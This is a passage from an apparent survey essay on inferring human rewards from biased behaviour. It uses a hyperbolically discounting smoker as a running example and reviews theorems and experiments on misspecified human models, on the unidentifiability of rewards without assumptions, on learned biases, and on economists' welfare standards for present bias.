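In the example from the first section, the smoker gets a reward of 3 from a cigarette and −5 from a rough morning, with a true $\gamma$ of 0.9, so smoking is worth −1.5. An observer who assumes 0.91 will accept any pair of rewards for which the cigarette's reward plus 0.91 times the morning's equals −1.5. An assistant that plans with those rewards at the correct rate of 0.9 will usually rank smoking as the worse option. It gets this wrong only if the inferred rewards are very large. The table shows how large they have to be.

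| Assumed $\gamma$ | Inferred rough morning worse than | Inferred cigarette better than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.901 | −1,500 | 1,350 |
| 0.91 | −150 | 135 |
| 0.95 | −30 | 27 |
| 0.99 | −17 | 15 |

A smaller error in the discount rate needs a more extreme reward to do the same damage, but some reward is always extreme enough.

If the assistant also plans at the wrong rate, the two mistakes cancel, and it ranks smoking below abstaining by exactly 1.5. In this environment, it will then recommend whatever the person does most often, so it won't help someone who usually smokes but wants to quit.

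In longer problems, the error can be large without such extreme rewards, because the remainder can build up. Suppose a person with a $\gamma$ of 0.99 can enter a state and stay there forever, and the observer assumes 0.98. The remainder is $-0.01\,\Phi$ at every step. Discounted at 0.99, it adds up to $-\Phi$ over an endless stay, the full size of the potential. A patient person's rewards are therefore the easiest to distort in this way.

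### Wrong probabilities and nearly indifferent people

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for an observer who has the transition probabilities slightly wrong. This matters for prospect theory because someone who overweights a small probability acts much as if that probability were larger. The raffle ticket has a 0.01 chance of winning, but the person gives winning a decision weight of 0.055. If winning is worth $x$ and losing is worth $y$, the person values the ticket at $0.055x + 0.945y$, while the observer thinks they value it at $0.01x + 0.99y$. These values differ by $0.045(x-y)$, which again has no limit if $x$ and $y$ can be anything. The comparison isn't exact, since in prospect theory the weight of an outcome also depends on how it ranks among the others.

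Another of their theorems shows that when the policy contains even a small error, whether from the wrong model or too little data, no behavioural model that responds smoothly to rewards can guarantee a STARC distance below 1. Suppose smoking is worth +0.01 to one person and −0.01 to another. At $\beta=4$, the first smokes on 51 days in 100 and the second on 49. An observer could easily confuse the two, although their rewards rank smoking and not smoking in opposite order. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't help, because one can add the same large shaping term to both reward functions.

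This last result is less alarming than it looks, because the STARC distance ignores scale. Confusing these two people therefore counts as the worst possible error, even though neither would lose more than 0.01 a day from it. The discount-rate theorem is a more serious concern, because the large rewards in the table would make an assistant's error large.

### Conditions that keep the error small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful answer to the same question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$, such as the value of reaching a goal, and the observer chooses the parameters that make the recorded behaviour most likely.

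For any dataset from a task with continuous actions, such as steering, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose reward the observer still gets badly wrong. This person greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions around each one in the dataset, but only if they have a particular true reward, which can be very different from the inferred one. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the bias has to match the actions that the observer happened to record.

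They then prove that, under two assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. $D$, on the right, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the person visits, between the person's real policy $\pi^*$ and the policy the observer's model predicts for the true reward. One assumption is that a single reward fits the behaviour best. The other is strong log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the parameters change, with a curvature of at least $c$.

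With unlimited data, the inferred parameters fit the behaviour best, and the true parameters fit it worse by at most $D$. Because of the curvature, moving away from the best-fitting parameters worsens the fit by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance. The squared distance between the true and inferred parameters is therefore at most $2D/c$. Making $D$ a hundred times smaller with a better model makes the bound on the distance only ten times smaller.

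Strong log-concavity rules out actions that become less attractive as a reward grows and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues admit that such actions can occur in ordinary problems. In one small gridworld, going up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

They also derive a bound for a wrong discount rate. The divergence is at most

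$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. It shrinks in proportion to the error in $\gamma$, which is the reassurance that Skalse and Abate's theorem denies. But it's too loose to say much about actual sizes. With two actions, rewards up to 1 and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.91, it limits the divergence to 4.4. A model that predicted a coin toss for someone who always made the same choice would have a divergence of only 0.69.

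The main theorem is even less informative about the smoker with the harm two days later. The standard observer infers a net value of +0.67 instead of −6, a squared error of about 44. The curvature for this observer is $16p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of smoking, and at a net value of −6 it is about $6 \times 10^{-10}$. The divergence is about 22, so the theorem guarantees only that the squared error is below roughly 70 billion. The theorem is useful when the observer's model is nearly right, but its bound is too loose to be informative when the model omits the bias that matters most.

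### Experiments with small errors

Hong and colleagues also looked for a stable relationship in practice between error in the assumed model and error in the inferred reward. In three gridworlds, an agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a more dangerous route to a goal worth 3, and an observer had to infer the goal's value. The researchers gave the agent either too low a discount rate or too much confidence that its moves would go as intended, and gradually increased the bias. The error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence between the policies, without sudden jumps.

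The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the position of the pad, and the simulated players either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game. The final experiment used recordings of ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program learned to imitate them, and the observer's model of the player changed in stages from a near-optimal player to this imitation. The observer inferred the pad's position more accurately as its model improved.

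These experiments tested natural biases rather than ones chosen to cause large errors, so they are good evidence that small modelling errors are often harmless. But each experiment involved only one unknown number. Potential shaping can't be applied to the position of a landing pad, so the experiments left out the kind of ambiguity that makes small modelling errors harmful in Skalse and Abate's theorem. The experimenters also gave the human players their goal, and the players' mistakes came from a lack of skill rather than from conflicting preferences like the smoker's.

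### How much weight to give the worst case

The two groups' theorems are compatible because they cover different sets of rewards. If a reward function can assign any number to any transition, potential shaping changes the reward without changing the behaviour. The curvature in that direction is zero, so $c$ is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound becomes infinite. Hong and colleagues treat whether behaviour identifies a unique reward as a separate question from how much a wrong model matters. For a wrong discount rate, the two questions can't be separated, because the error enters through exactly the reward changes that behaviour doesn't reveal. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems no unique reward exists, and that the plain distance between parameters can be small even when the rewards rank policies in opposite order.

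How serious the error is therefore depends on how much the observer can assume about the reward beforehand. If the observer in the table's example knows that the cigarette is worth 3, assuming a rate of 0.91 instead of 0.9 changes the inferred value of the morning from −5 to −4.95. If it knows only that every reward is between −20 and 20, assuming 0.91 can't make smoking look better than abstaining, but assuming 0.99 still can.

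Skalse and Abate accept that their definition of robustness is strict, because a single bad pair of rewards violates it, and they describe a more forgiving version. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards, and the algorithm always picks a reward from that set if one fits the data. If the model is robust within the set, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the inferred reward is close to the true one. But it is hard to find a set that leaves out the bad pairs and still contains the person's true reward. If a reward is zero for all but one transition, as in their example, a wrong discount rate doesn't affect which policies are best, but few human preferences are that simple.

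The hopeful results are probably the better guide when an engineer describes driving with five well-chosen features and gets the discount rate slightly wrong. They are a poor guide when the reward function is a large neural network, which can represent very strange rewards, or when the person plans over a long period. In those cases, the observer depends on its prior, or on any preference the algorithm has for simple rewards, to avoid inferring a bad reward.

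Hyperbolic discounting, the bias of most interest here, isn't a small error in either sense. In 2024, Skalse and Abate left open whether their theorem had a counterpart for hyperbolic discounting. Their later work on the ambiguity that remains under a correct hyperbolic model suggests that it does. But an observer who ignores discounting misreads the smoker even though the smoker's rewards of 4 and −10 are not extreme.

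The guarantee in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It assumes that the reward is limited in size and is a weighted sum of known features, which excludes the extreme rewards in the table. In the paper's method, the observer chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, for example by changing the friction of the objects a robot handles. The observer first tries each environment in turn, then picks the ones likely to reduce its uncertainty most. The inferred reward was as useful in the available environments as those from other methods that needed up to five times as many demonstrations.

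Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who don't fit the assumed model, but the guarantees then allow an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimum. That error is small for a skilled robot operator who is slightly off. The smoker, by their own undiscounted rewards, loses 6 on each of 94 days in 100, which is 94 per cent of the most anyone could lose by smoking, so a guarantee that allows an error proportional to that loss probably rules out very little.

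## Learning the bias from data, and why simplicity does not settle it

The method of Evans and colleagues works only if the true bias is on a list written beforehand. Learning the bias from behaviour would avoid the need for a list, but the observer would then have to infer two unknowns, the reward and the behavioural model, from only the behaviour they produce together.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

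In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone places no limit on the reward when the bias must also be learned. They assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help. Even so, for every policy and every reward function, there is a behavioural model that turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, since one can always choose a model that produces the same policy whatever the reward is.

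Watching the person in new environments can help with some of the ambiguities in earlier sections, but not with this one, because a behavioural model that ignores the reward can match whatever the person does there too.

An assistant can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, some reward makes it lose at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could lose. Suppose it must either keep cigarettes in the house or throw them out, and each option could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the smoker. The largest possible loss is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy has a lower limit.

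### Three empty explanations of the smoker

The model in the one-line proof gives one explanation of the smoker's behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe two others that are just as uninformative. Each explanation pairs a reward with a behavioural model, and they call such uninformative pairs degenerate. Their policies are deterministic, so the smoker in this example smokes every day and always refuses tomorrow's cigarette when the choice is binding.

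| Pair | Rewards | Behavioural model |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Smoke today's cigarette and refuse tomorrow's, whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | 1 for smoking today's cigarette or refusing tomorrow's, 0 for doing otherwise | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for smoking today's cigarette or refusing tomorrow's, 0 for doing otherwise | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |

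All three pairs reproduce every choice the smoker makes, but an assistant would treat the smoker differently under each. With the indifferent pair, it has no reason to do anything for the smoker. With the greedy pair, it concludes that every choice so far was perfect and buys more cigarettes. With the anti-greedy pair, it concludes that every choice was as bad as possible, so it withholds today's cigarette and promises one for tomorrow.

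### Why a preference for short explanations does not help

Many explanations fit any set of observations, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length.

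A pair that fits the behaviour contains everything needed to produce the policy, because one only has to apply the behavioural model to the reward. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy at a small extra cost, $c_1$. A program for the policy also becomes a program for a degenerate pair at a small cost, $c_2$. For the greedy pair, the programmer adds a line that gives 1 to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to the others, and a loop that finds the highest number. So

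$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\text{policy}) + c_2 \;\le\; K(\text{any pair that fits}) + c_1 + c_2.$$

No pair that fits can be much simpler than the degenerate ones, but the true pair could be much more complicated. If it needed 1,000 more bits than a degenerate pair, about 125 characters of code, the prior odds against it would be about $10^{301}$ to 1. Observing more behaviour wouldn't change those odds, since both pairs would fit all of it. In a talk on the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to make people "fully rational", meaning that every decision they make is the best one possible.

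Simplicity also fails to separate a reward from its opposite. Suppose the smoker's reward is −4 for the pleasure and +10 for the harm, and the smoker picks the option with the lowest hyperbolically discounted value. Smoking today is then worth $-4 + 10/3 = -0.67$, which is lower than 0, so the smoker smokes. Tomorrow's cigarette is worth $-4/2 + 10/4 = +0.5$, so the smoker refuses it. The opposite reward therefore predicts the same choices, and the program needs only two changes of sign.

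In the softmax formula, the sign-flipped smoker has a negative $\beta$. Earlier sections took $\beta$ to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want. Behaviour can't confirm this, because each choice has the same probability under $\beta = 4$ with one set of rewards as under $\beta = -4$ with the signs of those rewards reversed.

### Weak points in the argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character 0 stands for the smoker's true reward and bias, the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above add at most a constant to the program's length. They admit that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. In ordinary programming languages, the conversions seem to take only a few lines.

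In comments published by the conference NIPS (2018), a reviewer of the submitted version pointed out that the constant could still be large. If it is, the paper shows only that the degenerate pairs are among an enormous number of fairly simple ones. The reviewer asked for an upper bound, but the final paper gives none.

Even a small constant difference in length can matter, because under the simplicity prior 100 extra bits make an explanation about $10^{30}$ times less probable. If the true pair happened to be the shortest, an observer might find it even if the degenerate pairs were only slightly longer. The argument that simplicity will not identify the true pair therefore also requires that pair to be much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it informally.

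Their main reason is that a realistic account of human error is very detailed. For example, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account has to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people differed on which choice was rational in Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

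This shows that the true pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, so the shortest program that produces it must also be long. Perhaps the shortest way to compute what people do is to work out what someone with their wants and biases would do. Armstrong and Mindermann reply, plausibly but without proof, that the true pair has to record which choices are mistakes and how bad they are, and that behaviour doesn't contain this information.

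The sign-flipped reward is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the true pair is the shortest, its opposite is almost as short, and their ranking could depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for "highest" or for "lowest".

Simplicity alone does not identify the laws of physics either. A law that does nothing, combined with starting conditions that list every event, would be almost as short an explanation as any other. Physicists can still look for the real laws because they can set up new starting conditions and check whether the old laws hold. There is no similar test for the smoker, because nobody can give the smoker new preferences and check whether the old biases remain.

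Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy. Requiring only a simple reward allows the indifferent pair, and requiring only a simple behavioural model allows the greedy one. Requiring the two to be about equally complicated excludes all three degenerate pairs but still allows a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

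Looking inside the person might work better, but it requires knowing what each part of the person's algorithm stands for, and human brains have no such labels. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand bets against an opponent. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter the opponent by losing and have judged from his confident play that he will win. These opposite rewards lead to the same bet. Someone who knew what each part of her algorithm stood for could read it to see whether she was assessing the cards or the opponent.

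### Why better predictions are not enough

In 2015, before this theorem, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that unlimited data would not be enough. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, a problem Christiano thought was wide open.

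Machine learning usually judges a model by how accurately it predicts, but a model can predict a person's choices perfectly without identifying which were mistakes. A perfect model of the smoker predicts smoking on 94 days in 100. An assistant that is supposed to do better than the smoker has to know which parts of the smoker's behaviour not to imitate. It can learn this only from a model of the smoker's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

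Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, where an AI's advantage would come from making better decisions than people. He also thinks research on the mind may show that the question has no well-defined answer. Any principled answer to what the human brain optimises would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not what the observer wants to know.

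### Learning the bias in gridworlds

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an observer could learn a bias with only a few assumptions. They first assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, so a single behavioural model has to explain behaviour on many maps. A sign-flipped demonstrator also meets this condition, so the observer needs more. They tried two additions, in which the observer either knows the reward for some of the maps or assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

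The behavioural model is a neural network whose layers imitate the Bellman update. The network takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. The observer can keep the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its policies match the demonstrator's, or keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

The maps were random 14×14 gridworlds with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty, and moves sometimes went sideways. The observer had 8,000 demonstrations. The first algorithm trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The second algorithm was given none of the rewards. It first trained the network on 7,000 simulated optimal agents and used it to make an initial guess at the rewards behind all 8,000 demonstrations. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

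Shah and colleagues simulated 12 types of demonstrator. Six chose without noise: an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, and two agents that misjudged how reliably their moves would work. The other six were the same agents with softmax noise. They scored each inferred reward by having an agent plan optimally for it and measuring how much true reward that agent collected, as a percentage of the maximum.

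| Demonstrator | Assuming optimality | Assuming softmax | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, assumed near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 |
| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 |
| Optimal with noise | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Naive | 86 | 74 | 91 | 88 |
| Naive with noise | 53 | 77 | 98 | 76 |

On average, learning the bias beat both standard assumptions. With noisy naive demonstrators, though, the gain came entirely from the known rewards. The observer who knew none of the rewards got 76 per cent, about the same as one who assumed softmax.

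Using the network also lowered the scores. With an optimal demonstrator, an observer that used an exact calculation instead of the network got 98 per cent of the maximum, about ten points more than either learning method. The exact calculation assumed that the demonstrator was optimal, yet it got 96 per cent with the noise-free naive demonstrator, more than both methods that had learned the bias. It did very badly with most of the noisy demonstrators, but Shah and colleagues report no exact model with the right amount of noise. They conclude that learning the bias will be practical only when networks get better at planning.

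When the second algorithm started from an untrained network instead of one that imitated optimal agents, its average score fell from 86 to 3 per cent. Yet on maps with the same rewards but different walls, the version that started untrained correctly predicted 71 per cent of the naive demonstrator's moves, compared with 62 per cent for the version that started from optimal behaviour. The better predictor had learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted, which is the problem Christiano described.

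### Why naive discounting did so little harm

An observer who assumed optimality got 86 per cent from the noise-free naive demonstrators and 87 per cent from optimal ones. The small difference looks surprising after the example of the smoker, whose time inconsistency makes the standard observer get the sign wrong.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the observer only has to find the best square on the map, since walking there and staying collects nearly all the reward. A naive demonstrator that passes close to a smaller reward may stop at it. But the demonstrations show what the demonstrator would do from every square, and from many of them it presumably heads for the best one, so the observer can still identify that square.

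The smoker's daily record has nothing like those other squares. The smoker makes every choice about today's cigarette right beside the temptation, so the observer hardly ever sees the smoker choose the better option. The gridworld result is encouraging for observers who see people choose from many distances, but we can learn little from it about records of immediate choices.

### Calibrating on tasks with known rewards

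Known rewards made the biggest difference for the demonstrators most like the smoker. With people, the observer could choose the payoffs itself, for example in a computer game that pays money after different delays. It would learn from the game how a player discounts, then use that to interpret the player's choices about cigarettes.

This requires people to have the same bias in both tasks. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, because people may use rules of thumb that suit one kind of task. Thaler's respondents discounted small sums far more steeply than large ones, so a discount rate from a money game may not apply to smoking. For the smoker, a moderately wrong $k$ would distort the size of the inferred harm but not hide that smoking does more harm than good.

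The rewards in the game are not entirely certain either. Someone who pays players for points assumes that they want the money, rather than to finish quickly or try odd strategies. This is usually a safe assumption, but it comes from general knowledge of people, not from the record of their moves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They argue that humans must share some of them, because we often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

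### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with experience. Someone new to a film service may watch several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, so an observer would be wrong to treat the early choices as settled preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out what an observer can infer from such a person's choices under two models of learning.

In the first model, the person is a no-regret learner, which means that their average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well at identifying the best action by guessing whatever the learner did last, but can't learn how much better that action is. Suppose someone watches thrillers from the first day and never tries anything else. Their choices fit a no-regret learner if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, but also if all genres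 are worth the same, so no algorithm can tell these cases apart.

In the second model, the learner makes softmax choices based on estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values over time. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and converts the frequencies into rewards, as in the first section's example of smoking on 70 evenings in 100. If the learner's total error after $t$ choices is at most $\sqrt{t}$, its average error is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. The observer's average error also shrinks towards zero, though somewhat more slowly. The observer learns more in this model because the learner keeps making small mistakes that show how it ranks the other options.

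In both models, people eventually stop being wrong about what they want, but the smoker's error doesn't fade. After years of smoking on 94 days in 100, the smoker would look like someone who had finished learning and found that they like cigarettes.

### Drivers who overlook things

A person may also choose badly because they failed to notice something. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that the observer knows the reward and has to infer what the person tends to overlook.

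Their simulated driver first decides which objects to take into account, then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The driver is more likely to consider a set of objects if it leads to a good plan, if it is small, and if it fits the driver's habits. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, may habitually ignore ice. The observer adjusts the strength of each habit until the recorded routes are as probable as possible under the model.

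With 125 routes from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the observer recovered habits about ice and traffic cones well, but habits about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is 100, compared with 10 for a cone, so even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually takes them into account. Habits are therefore hardest to detect where following them would bring the largest penalty. Banerjee and colleagues also ran the method on ten real traffic scenes, where 12 minutes of simulated driving per driver was enough. They have not yet tried it on human drivers.

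Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard IRL could explain an inattentive driver by inferring a liking for ice. The observer could fit a bonus for driving on ice between cones, along with the driver's randomness and discount rate. The best-fitting simulated driver behaved much more randomly than the real one, sometimes missed the destination, and mostly used only one of two ice patches that the real driver crossed about equally often. But they let very little of the reward vary, and a more flexible reward function might have hidden the poor fit, as it did with the cigarettes chosen at home and at the clinic.

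### Demonstrators with different faults

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not model demonstrators' errors. It uses a declared upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. The observer keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within the limit.

This can work even if no demonstrator is good. In one test, a 20×20 gridworld contained 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward, so a smaller number is better. Their method improved from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with 20. A maximum-entropy method stayed at about 0.55, because it gives high rewards to common behaviour, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators took the long way round at each shortcut.

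They found a similar pattern with a small language model and five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. When the observer had all five demonstrators, the reward from their method ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

Whoever sets the limit has to know roughly how irrational the smoker is, which is much of what the observer is trying to find out. Suppose the net value of a cigarette can lie between −1 and 1, and is really −1. Smoking on 94 days in 100 then loses an average of 0.94 a day. If the limit on this loss is set at 0.1, the observer rules out every value below about −0.11, including the true one. A limit of 0.94 or more keeps the true value but rules out nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits by trial and error when nobody knows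 them, and they call for more principled methods.

Adding a second person who rarely smokes, with a limit of 0.1, would rule out large positive values. But this assumes the second person wants the same things as the smoker. The method also helps most when the demonstrators' faults differ, as they did with the shortcuts. If everyone in the data overweights immediate rewards, other people's behaviour won't correct for the smoker's bias.

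### Exposing a bias by intervening

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of them. The observer sees which options the user picks but not the results.

Suppose two options succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time, and the user overlooks a quarter of all successes. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 60 and 30 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method using only their choices can distinguish these two people better than chance. In simulations, trained classifiers were right 50 per cent of the time.

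Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. A user who is confident in an option tends to overlook its failures, and may stay with a poor option forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds. To detect the bias, the observer makes an option fail repeatedly and sees whether the user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have abandoned it. The observer's best guess was right at least 95 per cent of the time after 16 rounds if it could force the user to keep trying the option, and after 27 rounds if it could only make the option fail once the user had freely chosen it.

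The test can't detect the user who overlooks a quarter of all successes, because that user perceives failures correctly. Biechy and colleagues note that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users and damage their trust, and they argue for a strict ban on fabricated outcomes in practice. They have tested the method only on simulated users, and real people might stop choosing an option because they are tired or suspicious.

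A binding offer about tomorrow's cigarette is a gentler intervention, since it adds a choice without falsifying anything. Both tests compare behavioural models the observer already has in mind. Neither could detect that the observer had reversed the signs of both the rewards and the behavioural model, because a smoker with the opposite of each would accept and refuse exactly the same offers.

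## Which of the smoker's preferences should count

Calling the daily cigarette a mistake assumes that the smoker's real preference is to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't confirm this, so whoever builds the observer has to argue for it on other grounds. Economists have debated the same question for decades, because a government that taxes cigarettes for smokers' own good has to decide what is good for them.

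### The long-run view

In *Studying Optimal Paternalism, Illustrated by a Model of Sin Taxes*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) wrote that economists deserve to be ignored if they insist that becoming a heroin addict must be optimal merely because the addict chose it. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the extra weight on immediate rewards as an error and judge welfare by a person's long-run preferences. With Laibson's weights, this means setting $\beta$ to 1 and leaving $\delta$ unchanged.

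One argument for this standard is that the short-run preference appears only when a reward is close. People then take the reward in a way that their "long-run selves" don't appreciate, as O'Donoghue and Rabin put it.

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, applied the long-run standard to cigarette taxes. They point out that a smoker voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow would vote by their long-run preferences. They estimate that a pack costs the smoker 30.45 dollars in lost life alone, about 100 times the estimated cost to other people. A smoker with a modest present bias, who gives everything beyond the current month a tenth less weight, ignores about 3 dollars of that. The best tax is somewhat lower, because smokers who know their weakness already hold back a little. Gruber and Köszegi conclude that it should be at least about a dollar a pack, on top of any tax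 for harm to others. The average cigarette tax was then 65 cents.

With Laibson's weights, the smoker's preferences are the same from every date before the cigarette, apart from scale, but with a hyperbola they depend on how far ahead the smoker is looking. The table shows this for the invented smoker, whose cigarette brings a pleasure of 4 and a harm of 10 two days later. The table's values are in units of reward at the time of smoking, so the value of −0.5 from a day ahead becomes −1.

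| Days before the cigarette | Net value of smoking | Largest harm the smoker would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.67 | 12 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 8 |
| 7 | −4.0 | 5 |
| 30 | −5.4 | 4.3 |

The net value approaches −6, the undiscounted total, as the distance grows. An observer that takes the long-run view would report a value close to −6, and an assistant would try to keep cigarettes out of the house.

But people can also make mistakes when they choose in advance. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which workers chose a snack for the following week. They chose unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, even if the snack would arrive at the same time. Voorhoeve, commenting on Rabin's work, lists this tendency to judge future wants by current desires as a separate bias.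 A smoker who has just finished a cigarette may likewise underestimate tomorrow's craving.

### Smoking as a consistent plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy argue that even strong addictions are usually rational. In their model, each cigarette adds to a stock of past consumption, which makes the next cigarette more attractive and lowers later well-being. The addict foresees both effects and smokes because he still expects to be better off overall. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but think that stress or grief often caused the addiction and that these people would be even unhappier without the drug.

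Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act when they find a way to raise the long-term benefits sufficiently above the short-term costs. Suppose a smoker discounts exponentially, by a factor of 0.95 a day, and values being free of cigarettes at 1 a day, or 20 in total. If withdrawal costs 30, the smoker keeps smoking and can sincerely say they would like to be a non-smoker. A treatment that reduced the cost to 15 would make them quit.

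On this view, an observer should report that smoking is worth 0.67 more than abstaining, all things considered. An assistant could look for an easier way to quit, but locking the cigarettes away would make the smoker worse off. This endorsement of smoking is weaker than it sounds, because Becker and Murphy count people as rational however steeply they discount the future, as long as they do so consistently.

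The theory predicts that smokers will cut down when they learn that prices will rise. Gruber and Köszegi tested this with American birth records, which show how much each mother smoked. Smoking fell after states passed a tax increase but before it took effect, so at least some smokers look ahead. However, people can look ahead and still have preferences that are inconsistent over time. Gruber and Köszegi's model, in which smokers are present-biased, predicts the same fall, and their data were too imprecise to distinguish the two models.

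The invented smoker doesn't fit the theory well. A consistent person might put off a painful attempt to quit while looking for a better method, but wouldn't repeatedly decide not to smoke the next day and then smoke anyway.

### Counting only choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) proposes a standard that never overrules choice. Roughly, it ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice between them changes with circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as the timing of the choice, the standard leaves the two unranked.

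Suppose a cigarette's pleasure is always 4 but its harm varies. As the last column of the table shows, the smoker refuses the cigarette at any distance if the harm is above 12 and accepts it at any distance if the harm is below 4. The actual harm of 10 lies between these limits, so the choice depends on the distance, and an observer would report no ranking of smoking and abstaining. A smoker who sometimes slips will occasionally choose either option under any circumstances, so someone has to decide beforehand which choices are random slips.

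The standard is more useful for comparing longer plans. Even with a cigarette at hand, the smoker would rather accept an immediate three-day ban than smoke on all three days. The ban takes away a cigarette worth 0.67 to the smoker today, but it also prevents tomorrow's, which the smoker values today at −0.5, and the next day's, at −0.67. A longer ban is better still. An observer could therefore report, without overruling any of the smoker's choices, that the smoker prefers quitting now to smoking every day. Gruber and Köszegi similarly prove that a small cigarette tax makes the smoker better off as judged by the smoker's own preferences at every date.

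This agreement doesn't make the smoker quit. The smoker would like a ban that starts tomorrow even better than one that starts now, and will feel the same way tomorrow.

To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out choices a person made when something impaired their ability to pay attention, process information or carry out their intentions. If a craving counts as an impairment, only the advance choices remain, and the observer reports that the smoker prefers to abstain. But the observer then needs evidence about how cravings affect thinking, which a list of choices doesn't contain.

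### Two systems and the effort of resisting

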